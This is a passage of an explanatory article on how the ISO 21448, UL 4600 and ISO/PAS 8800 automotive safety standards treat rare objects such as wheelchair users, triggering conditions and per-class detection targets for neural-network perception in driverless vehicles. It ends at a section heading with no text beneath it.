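# How ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat rare objects and triggering conditions

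## The three standards and what an average score leaves out

A car that brakes by itself in an emergency, or drives with nobody at the wheel, must work out from sensor data what is on the road around it, a task called perception. Neural networks now do much of this work. Developers train them on labelled camera images, and often on radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), to recognise cars, pedestrians and signs in new data. The networks tend to do well on objects that are common in their training data but are less reliable on a rare class, meaning a type of object that seldom appears on the road or in the data, such as a wheelchair user or an overturned lorry.

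Three documents are relevant to how a developer can show that a vehicle with such a model is safe enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and the American safety organisation UL publishes UL 4600. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and all are for sale. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for each of its documents and offers the opening pages as a free preview.

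### ISO 21448: hazards with nothing broken

Safety engineering for cars long concentrated on parts that fail. The main standard for this, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover how well those systems perform when they work as designed, such as when a camera and a neural network have no faults but still fail to detect a pedestrian. The draft of its next edition, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, keeps that exclusion.

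ISO 21448, published in June 2022 to replace a provisional 2019 version, covers this gap. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the preview of the 2022 edition describes as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by gaps in the specification or by the technology's performance limits (ISO, 2022). ISO calls both weaknesses functional insufficiencies.

The standard applies to emergency systems such as automatic braking and to driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system does not need a driver to do so. Below Level 5, developers design the vehicle to operate only on certain roads and in certain weather, traffic and other conditions, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). The standard does not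 cover cyberattacks. It also excludes airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted test methods.

ISO 21448 describes a development process. The developer specifies the function, identifies the hazards and sets how much remaining risk is acceptable. The developer then looks for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that expose them, and changes the design in response. Before deciding whether to release the system, the developer tests it on known scenarios and estimates the risk from unknown ones. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release.

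### UL 4600: the case for a vehicle without a driver

UL 4600 covers fewer kinds of vehicle than ISO 21448 but more topics. The third edition (UL, 2023) applies to operation without human supervision, so a lane-keeping assistant that relies on an attentive driver belongs under ISO 21448 instead. The standard governs the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a trade-press article on the first edition of April 2020, quotes the standard's lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University: "We're standardizing the safety case." A developer may use any sensors and software but must follow the standard's rules in arguing that the result is safe.

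Most of UL 4600's roughly 290 pages consist of requirements followed by long lists of prompt elements, which are matters that a safety case has to consider. Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" questions. They cover events such as lightning striking a moving vehicle and rare objects such as black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road.

A developer can answer many prompts by excluding the matter from the ODD, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow but which may still meet an unforecast shower in the middle of a trip. The developer has to argue in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and give evidence that this will happen rarely enough where the vehicle is deployed. The rule is harder to satisfy for rare objects than for weather, because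 an operator can call vehicles back when the forecast is bad but has no comparable way of keeping wheelchair users off a city street.

UL 4600 describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Design teams are expected to add to its prompt lists, and the standard does not specify what level of risk society should accept.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the AI component

Of the three standards, only ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on the learned model itself. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a type of ISO document that needs less agreement than a full International Standard and so can appear sooner. The document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems in vehicles and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers slightly more than ISO 21448, which applies only where safety depends on awareness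 of the surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance comes under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers an AI component's life cycle, from safety requirements through datasets, testing and safety analysis to measures in operation. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't go into detail on particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also doesn't cover hazard analysis, which is done for the whole vehicle. A team that builds a pedestrian detector therefore needs someone else's analysis of what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian before it can say how many misses are too many.

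ISO also acknowledges in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reducing the remaining risk to an acceptable level, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Instead, the document offers principles for an assurance argument, its term for the part of the safety argument that concerns the AI. Each project has to build this argument itself.

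### How they fit together, and where they stand in December 2026

Several of these documents apply together to a driverless taxi. ISO 26262 covers its faults, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without faults, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the argument about its learned components. UL 4600 covers the system as a whole, and UL expressly allows a safety case to draw on conformity with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on designing and demonstrating safe Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 do not apply to an assistance system with a driver in charge.

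The ISO documents in this group are all under revision, but the published editions remain in force. A study of the working draft for the second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, began on 3 July 2026. The revision of ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, is further along. Its drafts went out on 14 October 2026 for a twelve-week ballot that runs into January 2027. ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

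ISO/PAS 8800 faces the largest change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has dropped a plan to reissue it as a specification in two parts. On 7 October, ISO instead registered projects for two full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will cover general requirements that hold for any AI technology. Later parts are to add refinements for specific methods, including machine learning. A separate technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, has been in preparation since June 2026. Anyone who builds a safety case for a learned detector now will probably work from the 2024 text for some time.

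UL 4600 has been the steadiest. When the first edition came out, updates were expected roughly every year. The second edition followed in March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition, dated 17 March 2023, added self-driving trucks. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's store still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition.

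### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 provides the terms used in all of this work, and one of its examples shows how they connect. An automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. ISO does not specify it, but it could be a large sign on the outside of a bend, straight ahead of the car and lit by a low sun. The same condition would be harmless to a system without the matching weakness. Here it exposes a functional insufficiency, the limited accuracy of the model that classifies objects. The perception component then reports a vehicle that does not exist, which is an output insufficiency. The brakes respond as designed, and this needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. Harm occurs only if the scenario contains something more, such as a car close behind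 whose driver cannot stop in time. When a detector misses an object, the sequence is the same, except that the hazardous behaviour is a failure to brake.

A detector's error rate differs from the rate of dangerous events because a wrong output does not always affect braking. If a car brakes only when camera and radar agree, a camera error matters only when the radar makes a matching one. ISO 21448 calls the camera's weakness in this case a multiple-point functional insufficiency. A weakness that is enough on its own is a single-point one. The standard also calls a triggering condition "potential" until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, so a developer's first list will consist largely of unconfirmed conditions.

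Rare objects can enter this chain in two ways. The first is a performance insufficiency, where the specification covers the object but the system handles it poorly. For example, a developer lists wheelchair users among the types that the system should recognise, but the trained model misses many of them. Better data or a better model may fix this. The second is an insufficiency of specification, where nobody thought to include the object. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process properly because the specification omits it. Someone has to discover that the sign exists before the developer can address the problem.

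With learned models, the line between a gap in the specification and a failure of the model is less clear than the definitions suggest. If the specification lists only "pedestrian", and the model detects people on foot but misses people in wheelchairs, one engineer will blame the model and another will blame the specification. Both have a point, and the choice affects who has to act next and what they have to do.

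### What detection scores measure

To score a detector, a tester runs it on images in which people have already marked and named the objects. The detector outputs boxes, each with a class label and a confidence value. A box counts as a true positive (TP) if its label is right and it overlaps sufficiently with a marked object; otherwise it is a false positive (FP). A marked object without a matching box is a false negative (FN), or a miss. Three ratios follow:

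- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the objects present that the detector finds;
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN), which equals 1 − recall.

A miss rate means little without its unit. A camera records many images, or frames, as a car approaches a pedestrian. A detector that misses the pedestrian in every other frame may still give the car ample time to brake, while one that misses the pedestrian in every frame gives it none. A per-frame rate adds both kinds of miss together, whereas a per-encounter rate distinguishes them by counting a miss only when the detector never finds the pedestrian in time.

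All three ratios also depend on a threshold, the confidence below which the system ignores a box. With a lower threshold, the system finds more objects but usually raises more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Mean average precision (mAP), a standard summary metric for object detectors, is the mean of that area over all classes. Because mAP covers the whole range of thresholds, while a car runs at a particular one, a good mAP doesn't show how often the car will miss a pedestrian.

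Recall pooled over all objects weights each class by how often it occurs, so thousands of correctly detected cars can hide the fact that a detector missed every wheelchair user. Mean average precision (mAP) weights classes equally, but when there are many classes, a failure in one lowers the mean only slightly, and gains in others can offset it. Neither metric reflects how much harm a miss would do.

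Scoring each class separately shows that the detector performs badly on wheelchair users, but it doesn't reveal the problem with the forgotten road sign. An object type that nobody listed normally has no label in the test images, so the detector can miss it every time without any of those misses being counted.

### What binds and what advises

How far the standards go beyond such scores depends on how binding each passage is, as well as on its content. ISO states that it drafted ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 under its common editorial rules, in which the verb shows how binding a statement is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a developer has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "can" a possibility. Notes and examples in the body of the text explain requirements but cannot add any. An annex is either normative, which makes it part of what the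 document requires, or informative, which means it gives guidance without adding requirements.

All four annexes in ISO 21448:2022 and all eight in ISO/PAS 8800:2024 are informative, though they contain much of the concrete material. ISO 21448's guidance on verification and validation is in an annex, as are ISO/PAS 8800's example of an assurance argument and its survey of typical performance metrics for machine learning. Because the annexes are informative, a developer who uses none of those metrics does not violate a requirement by that in itself.

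UL 4600 grades its prompt elements, from strongest to weakest, as mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Koopman said of the first edition that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", while the scope of the third edition calls for the developer to consider all prompt elements and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. The two statements are consistent if a developer can consider a prompt and conclude, with reasons, that it does not apply. On that reading, the developer of a driverless car must consider the black tyre tread on the black road and have an argument ready, even if the car never gets a detector for it.

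## Listing rare objects and triggering conditions

A safety argument can cover only the conditions someone has listed, so developers start by listing them. Suppose a company plans a driverless taxi whose ODD includes city streets after dark, and a wheelchair user crosses one of those streets. The wheelchair user sits low, has no walking gait and may be hard to see. All three standards give the developer a way to list this person, but a developer could follow any of them and still leave the person out.

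### ISO 21448: searching from both ends

Clause 7 of the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers the analysis of potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions (7.3) and an estimate of whether the system's response to them is acceptable (7.4). The analysis has separate parts for planning algorithms, for sensors and actuators, and for foreseeable misuse. A neural network that recognises objects presumably belongs with the sensors, since the standard divides a vehicle's work into sensing, planning and acting.

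The provisional 2019 version has the same two steps, but uses the older term "triggering events". It requires the developer to identify the events that can trigger potentially hazardous behaviour and to evaluate whether they are acceptable. A systematic method for this "can be established" but is not required, so going by the wording alone, a developer could meet the first requirement with a short brainstorming session.

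The 2019 text describes a better method, which is to search in two directions in parallel. One direction starts from known limitations of the components and looks for scenarios in which they would matter. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives an example in its account of the 2022 edition. A cruise control system relies on a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. From this limitation, the engineer identifies a scenario in which the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead on a curved road too late for the car to brake in time.

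The other direction starts from the surroundings and foreseeable misuse, and looks for limitations that they would expose. Conrad and Schildbach did this for a trajectory planner, the software that computes a car's path, on German motorways. Their ODD included the assumption that vehicles only drive forwards. They noted that vehicles sometimes reverse on a motorway, in congestion or around a police operation, and that the planner might then find no feasible path. An engineer who looked only at the planner would have had little reason to consider reversing vehicles.

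Recent summaries of the standard differ on where the analysis starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes searching for insufficiencies first and then for their triggering conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) begins with the ODD and the triggering conditions. The order affects which rare objects a team finds. A team that starts from insufficiencies will find only the objects related to insufficiencies it already knows about, whereas a team that starts from the ODD will find any objects it can think of, including ones that nobody has tested on the model.

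A team could identify the wheelchair user by starting from either the detector's weaknesses or the places where the vehicle will drive. An engineer who knows that the detector does badly on people whose legs are bent or hidden may ask who looks like that, but a team with only an aggregate score won't know about the weakness. Someone may instead list who uses the city's crossings at night. This fails if the team writes "pedestrian", assumes this covers everyone on the pavement, and moves on to another category, such as weather.

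### What the factor lists contain

ISO 21448 gives categories to work through when searching for triggering conditions. For sensors, the 2019 version includes weather, glare, mechanical disturbance, interference from other radars or lidars, poor reflection, range and response time. One of its examples is a heavy woollen coat, which can affect ultrasonic sensors. For algorithms, it lists location, road infrastructure, the behaviour of drivers and other road users, and driving scenarios such as a construction site or a car going the wrong way. It also suggests combining observed scenarios into new ones.

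These categories mostly describe the conditions around an object or how road users behave, and none is for unusual kinds of object. An engineer who works through the whole list for the taxi will consider glare, range and people stepping out unexpectedly, but will have to think of the wheelchair without the list's help. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses the concept more broadly and names unusual road users as triggering conditions alongside weather and glare.

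The annexes give more detail. In ISO's 2021 draft, one annex section covers constructing scenario factors and another covers adapting established safety analyses to find triggering conditions. All the annexes in the published edition are informative, so a developer may take a different approach.

The 2022 edition also has a table of recommended analysis methods, such as examining boundary values, functional dependencies or the system architecture. Conrad and Schildbach judged ten of them relevant to their planner and applied six. The four they set aside included the analysis of field experience and lessons learnt. That is understandable in a case study of a generic planner, but a company with vehicles on the road would lose a lot by skipping this analysis, because field reports are one of the likelier ways for a team to learn that its detector misses wheelchair users.

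A rare object can also be overlooked when a supplier and a carmaker divide the work. A supplier may develop a component before it knows which vehicle will use it, and the 2022 edition allows this if the supplier documents its assumptions. According to Conrad and Schildbach, the supplier gives the carmaker the triggering conditions it has found and its assumptions of use, and the carmaker checks whether those assumptions hold in the vehicle. If a supplier of pedestrian detectors has assumed that pedestrians are on foot but written only "pedestrians", the carmaker's check will not reveal that assumption.

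### Judging the system's response

Once a condition is on the list, the developer has to judge whether the system handles it well enough. Under the 2019 version, the system's response can count as acceptable without further improvement if it passes two tests. The probability that the system causes a hazardous event must be below the validation target, which the developer has already set under Clause 6. There must also be no "systematically unacceptable scenario" for a specific vehicle that could lead to a hazardous event.

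The second test looks beyond the average. ISO explains in a note that a very low probability across a fleet can still be unacceptable if the probability is high for a specific, systematic behaviour of the vehicle, such as an emergency braking system that always brakes excessively at a particular structure. Suppose that wheelchair users account for one in 2,000 of the taxi's encounters with people on foot or in wheelchairs, and that the taxi misses every one of them. This adds only 0.05 percentage points to the pooled miss rate, too little to notice. Under the second test, it would count as a failure that recurs whenever a wheelchair user crosses. ISO's example concerns a structure rather than a class of people, but the same reasoning applies.

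If the response isn't acceptable, the developer moves on to Clause 8 and changes the system. The options in the 2019 version include improving the sensors or algorithms, restricting the function, and handing control to the driver, though the last is not possible in a driverless taxi. The developer then repeats the analysis on the changed system.

### UL 4600: an ontology and a long list of reminders

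UL 4600 approaches the problem through the perception ontology, its term for the set of object types and states that a perception system is meant to distinguish. A simple ontology might consist of cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians, animals and a class for unknown obstacles. The developer must argue that the ontology covers the ODD acceptably and that its gaps do not create unacceptable risk.

A developer may have good reasons to use a coarse ontology that counts wheelchair users as pedestrians. Fewer classes mean more training examples for each, and a vehicle should stop for a person whether the person walks or rolls. But the safety argument then needs evidence that the detector finds wheelchair users about as reliably as people on foot, both by day and at night. It also needs evidence that the vehicle predicts their movement correctly, since someone in a powered wheelchair can set off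 without the leg movement that precedes a step. Merging the classes in the labelling instructions is dangerous if nobody has first measured how detection and prediction differ between them.

The prompt lists help guard against this kind of oversight. For example, they include a black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt, which is difficult because of the combination of object and background. A team that listed objects and road surfaces separately might well miss it.

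The scope of the third edition includes longer examples that are not prompts but show how much the lists are meant to cover. In one, a vehicle is the first to enter an unmarked farm field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales scattered about. In another, a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground, burning debris falling, and injured people calling for driverless taxis to take them to hospital. UL requires an argument that the risk in such places is acceptable, but does not require the vehicle to give full service there. Changes in object types over the vehicle's life are also in scope, so a list that was adequate at launch can become inadequate if, for example, a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

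The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), includes extensive prompts for light passenger and cargo vehicles but does not specifically attempt to do the same for other applications. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes UL 4600's lists as extensive but focused mainly on the system and the assurance process rather than on a full taxonomy of road hazards. ISO 21448 does roughly the opposite, giving a direction of search but only short lists of what to look for. A developer of a driverless vehicle would do well to use ISO's two-way analysis to generate entries and UL's prompts to find what that analysis left out.

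### Leaving something out of the ODD

Most developers will deal with some awkward prompts by excluding them from the ODD. As the snow example showed, they must then argue that the exclusion is itself safe. UL's second example is unpaved roads without lane markings. The developer argues that maps and geofencing (digital boundaries on where the vehicle may drive) will keep the vehicle off all such roads. But a paved road under repair can lose its markings for a few days while traffic still uses it, so the developer must also argue that the company will identify these roads quickly.

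So the developer has to show that the exclusion will mostly hold and what happens when it doesn't, such as the in-lane stop in the snow example.

Conrad and Schildbach's motorway ODD for their planner includes the entry "no pedestrians or bicycles". Under ISO 21448, they could have used their two-way analysis to challenge that entry, as they did with the assumption about reversing vehicles. Under UL 4600, the developer of a driverless vehicle would have to challenge it. People do get out of broken-down cars on motorways, and some of them use wheelchairs, so the safety case would need an argument about how often this happens and what the vehicle does then.

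Excluding wheelchair users is hardly an option for the city taxi, because the operator can't keep them off the street. The realistic danger is that someone excludes a type of object without declaring it. UL 4600 requires an argument for exclusion from the ODD "or similar approach". Leaving a type of object out of the ontology seems to fit that description, but the requirement helps only if someone notices the omission.

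### ISO/PAS 8800: from conditions to requirements on the model

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the list from the vehicle level to the AI component. The component's developer starts from the ODD and refines it into an input space, the range of situations and data that the AI system must handle. An ODD entry such as "city streets at night, with pedestrians" is too coarse to train or test a detector on. The developer must break it into properties that change what the detector receives, such as each pedestrian's distance, posture and clothing, the street lighting, and any objects blocking the view.

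This is probably the team's best chance, across all three procedures, of thinking of the wheelchair user. Once the team lists posture as a property, "seated" is an obvious value, and a wheelchair is an obvious reason for sitting in the road. A refinement that covers only distance, light and occlusion would look equally thorough on paper but miss the wheelchair.

The safety requirements on the AI system must then trace to triggering conditions or root causes. For the taxi, the triggering condition could be a seated person crossing a poorly lit street, and the root cause might be that the training data contain hardly any seated people. A requirement to detect such a person in time (with a number still to be set) would trace to both. A reviewer can then spot triggering conditions that have no requirement and question requirements that have no known origin.

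*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives an example of such a trace for a simulated vehicle's navigation software. The framework produces scenario layouts as structured text and runs them in a simulator built with the Unity game engine. When a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the framework flags the layout as a previously unknown hazardous scenario. A traceability matrix that follows ISO/PAS 8800 then links the layout and its measurements, as evidence, to specific claims in the safety argument.

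The layouts use a grid of symbols instead of realistic images, which makes it easy to turn a phrase like "narrow passage" or "occlusion" into a test. For the same reason, a test can include a wheelchair user hidden behind a parked van but cannot check whether a camera would recognise the wheelchair user in the open.

A team can also cut its analysis short by leaving out a component. ISO 26262 labels some components QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough and no special safety measures are needed against faults. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues from case studies that AI-based perception can have critical safety effects even in components with this label. A team that used the label to choose which components to analyze could miss important triggering conditions.

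Traceability shows that every listed condition led to a requirement, but not that the list is complete. If the vehicle-level analysis passed on "pedestrian crossing at night", the component team can write a requirement for pedestrians at night and trace it fully without considering wheelchair users.

### Generating conditions from an ontology

The standards give little guidance on how to produce a good list, so researchers have proposed their own methods. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents one ontology of things in the environment that can cause problems and another of the stages of perception, from receiving light or laser pulses to classifying the target. The environmental ontology separates objects the vehicle must respond to, such as pedestrians, from objects it should ignore, such as leaves,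 and from lighting and weather.

The analyst then takes one source of trouble at a time and pairs each of its properties with each stage of perception. For each pair, the analyst assumes the worst plausible value of the property and considers how it would affect that stage. For example, a box made of very unreflective material would weaken the returning laser signal. Finally, the analyst roughly rates each condition's probability and criticality on four-point scales.

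Xing and colleagues applied the method to their own self-driving road sweeper. It used a camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, and two lidars to detect other obstacles and kerbs. It did not combine the camera and lidar data. The researchers derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources, including pedestrians, litter and rain. They tested 20 of these on a campus road, after control runs with ordinary obstacles and pedestrians.

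Fifteen of the 20 conditions caused unexpected behaviour. In two cases, a safety driver had to step in to prevent a collision, once because of water drops on the lidar and once because of a thin rod sticking out from the roadside. In six, the sweeper misclassified a pedestrian and behaved riskily. In five, it hesitated to brake, and in the other two, it behaved in an unintended but not hazardous way.

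None of the 20 was a wheelchair user, but three were similar. A person squatting by the road and a person on a skateboard were both among the six risky cases, and a person sitting by the road made the sweeper hesitate. When the camera failed to recognise a squatting or skateboarding pedestrian, the lidar still detected something, but the sweeper treated it as a fixed obstacle and tried to drive round it instead of waiting. The sweeper would therefore have passed a test that checked only whether it had detected an object. A wheelchair user both sits and moves on wheels, so a vehicle of this design could plausibly treat one as a fixed obstacle too.

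The success rate of 15 in 20 can't be generalized to the other 67 conditions, because Xing and colleagues picked conditions they considered typical. It also doesn't measure how many conditions the method missed. An analyst could derive a wheelchair from properties in the ontology, such as a pedestrian's shape and accessories, but would still have to think of it.

### Finding conditions in the data

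In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), Adee, Gansch and colleagues started from recorded failures instead. They mounted four lidars on a car, collected data mostly on European highways, and used a neural network to detect objects in it. Two experts drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability table for each. It linked missed detections to factors such as occlusion, reflection and weather. Adee and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data and kept the rest for testing.

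Adee and colleagues then looked for scenes that the diagram explained badly. For each object in the test data, they calculated how often the training data contained an outcome at least as improbable, given the factors in the diagram. By chance alone, about 5% of objects should fall in the most improbable 5%. When a scene had more of these than expected by chance, they had the experts examine it and propose a cause. They then added the cause to the diagram and checked whether the number of badly explained scenes fell.

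In the analysis of missed detections, the experts examined 62 such scenes. They could not explain 29, and they drew ten candidate conditions from the other 33. Adee and colleagues tested three of the ten. Adding traffic density reduced the number of badly explained scenes by about 25%, and the experts accepted it. Adding the driving context, highway or urban, reduced it by only 4%, which they considered inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and just 863 urban ones. Adding whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving made the results worse, so they rejected it.

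One of the untested candidates was "cars loaded on a trailer", the kind of rare object a safety case needs to cover. It appeared in five scenes, but the method could not confirm it because there were no labels for it. Confirmed conditions therefore tend to be common ones. Another candidate, errors in the labels, was not a road condition.

For the wheelchair user, this method has an advantage over any list written at a desk. Even if the labels say only "pedestrian", an expert reviewing a cluster of unexplained misses would see the wheelchair. But the annotators must have marked the person, and the data must include enough city streets for the person to appear. Only 863 of about 200,000 points here were urban, so a wheelchair user would have been unlikely to appear.

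### Guidewords, language models and dashcam videos

The largest count comes from Czarnecki's catalogue of road hazards, compiled at the University of Waterloo. His method, GOBI, also starts from an ontology of the road environment and combines its elements with guidewords for unusual conditions, such as "unsecured", "exploding" or "oversize". For example, it produces "exploding manhole", a hazard for which New York's fire department recorded nearly 4,000 dispatches between 2009 and 2018. GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped generate candidate hazards and draft the analyses.

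This systematic first pass, made with the help of language models, produced about 100 hazardous conditions. Czarnecki then searched public videos and images for examples of each and kept finding hazards that were not on the list. The catalogue now has 347 conditions, more than three times as many as the first pass found, and supports them with 893 videos and 344 images.

This is the most useful figure available on how much a desk exercise misses, but it is only a lower bound. Czarnecki says the catalogue remains incomplete. Most of its recordings are from the United States and Canada. Most of its conditions come from scenes with human drivers, so it is weaker on things that cause problems only for a machine, like the black tyre tread. He also didn't test the conditions on a vehicle, so they are general hazards and not yet triggering conditions for any particular system.

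The pedestrian section of the catalogue has entries for people on stilts, on pogo sticks and in costume, but none for wheelchair users. The nearest is "disabled pedestrian on roadway". A developer using the catalogue as a checklist would still have to work out from that entry that some disabled pedestrians are seated and on wheels. Striking or strange scenes are over-represented in public videos, and a wheelchair user crossing a road is neither, though such scenes may be rare in a training set.

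### When the list is long enough

At some point the developer has to stop adding entries. The closest the ISO text comes to a stopping rule is an example in the 2019 version's passage on validation targets. If the developer works from a list of all known and relevant triggering events, the target can be to cover every event on it. If the developer searches for unknown events, the target is instead a level of statistical confidence, based on testing and field data, that they pose no unreasonable risk. The first target defines when work on the list is finished but doesn't define when to stop adding to it, and a shorter list is easier to cover.

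*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises ISO 21448:2022 for its assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before deployment. The standard allows for gaps in the requirements and for repeated rounds of experiment, but it is far from obvious how developers would know when the specification is complete enough.

A more natural rule would be to stop when further searching finds little new. Adee and colleagues consider a similar rule, which combines a threshold for badly explained scenes with the experts' judgement, and concede that the model could meet it and still be incomplete. Czarnecki's figures also show that a team can run out of ideas at 100 entries when a different method would add 247 more, so teams should test the list with a different search from the one that produced it.

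Two independent searches would allow a rough estimate of how many conditions both missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one team lists 60 conditions, another lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every condition is equally easy to find. Real teams tend to think of and overlook the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out specific cases hidden by a broad entry, such as a wheelchair user when both teams list only "pedestrian".

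Czarnecki suggests limiting the list by what is reasonable to expect. If a hazard is foreseeable and a skilled, alert human driver could handle it, an automated vehicle should handle it at least as safely. This rule would put the wheelchair user on the list without any statistics, but it provides no way to determine when the search is complete.

None of the three standards sets a number of conditions, or a rate of new finds, at which a developer may stop searching. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to show sufficiency in its assurance argument. UL describes the prompt lists in UL 4600 as non-exhaustive and states that the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety. Koopman says in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that work under UL 4600 is finished when the independent assessor signs off, so the search ends on a person's judgement.

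## Setting performance targets for each class

No detector finds every object in every condition, so once the wheelchair user is on the list, someone has to decide how often the taxi may miss one. That rate should follow from how much harm the vehicle may acceptably cause. ISO 21448 gives a way to turn accepted harm into a test result for the whole vehicle, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the requirements on the AI component, and UL 4600 names two error rates that the safety case has to report. According to published accounts, none of the three documents requires a developer to set a separate target for each class.

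### From accepted harm to a test result

In ISO 21448, the acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk that counts as acceptable for the vehicle function. The validation target is a measurable result, such as hours driven without a given event, that shows the vehicle meets the criterion.

The developer first decides which hazards need a criterion. Under Clause 6 of the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, a hazard needs none if the people involved can generally control it or if it harms nobody. The developer doesn't consider how often the situation arises, as they would under ISO 26262. For the most severe and least controllable hazards, the ISO 26262 table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* runs from level D, the strictest, for common situations down to level A for very rare ones. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023),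 in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that ISO 21448 gives no general reason for leaving frequency out. The omission helps with rare classes, since a team can't dismiss a missed wheelchair user at this stage just because the taxi seldom meets one.

For the hazards that remain, Clause 6.5 gives several rationales for choosing a criterion. Under GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Under a positive risk balance, it must prevent more harm than it causes. ALARP means reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, and minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. GAMAB and positive risk balance both compare totals, so a vehicle can satisfy either while endangering a particular group more than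 human drivers do.

The criterion doesn't have to be a number. Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 don't require anyone to quantify risk. The "shall" statements in these clauses are abstract and appear only in the objectives. On this reading, a developer can conform without a numerical target for the vehicle, let alone for each class.

Clause 7.4 of ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring developers to protect particular classes. In the 2022 edition, the developer must show that the remaining risk is below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario could lead to "unreasonable risk for specific road users", as Putze and colleagues quote it. The 2019 version referred to a specific vehicle, so the newer wording fits a wheelchair user better. But the clause sets no numerical target and covers only known scenarios, so it doesn't protect a class whose missed detections are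 hidden in a pooled score.

Where a developer does use numbers, the guidance annex shows how to get from the criterion to the target. Its example is an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for nothing. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains, the annex accepts needless braking if it is no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions. Suppose it is 2 million kilometres (an invented figure). The test distance without a single needless braking is then

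test distance = −ln(α) / accepted rate,

where α is the chance, chosen by the developer, that a system worse than the criterion passes by luck. With α at 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test vehicles must cover 6 million kilometres.

That is a strict test, because most needless braking hurts nobody. Annex C.2 therefore lets the developer break the accepted harm rate into factors:

accepted harm rate = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that the surroundings make it dangerous × chance that nobody can avert the harm × chance that the harm is severe enough to count.

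If a car is close behind in one case out of five, its driver reacts too late in half of those cases, and every resulting collision counts, then the acceptable rate of needless braking is ten times the acceptable collision rate. This reduces the test distance to 600,000 kilometres.

Putze and colleagues find two faults in the formula that matter for rare classes. It treats one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of the harm, when the developer should add up the contributions from all causes. It also treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the vehicle. For example, a taxi's preference for certain streets affects which road users it meets.

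### Dividing the budget among classes

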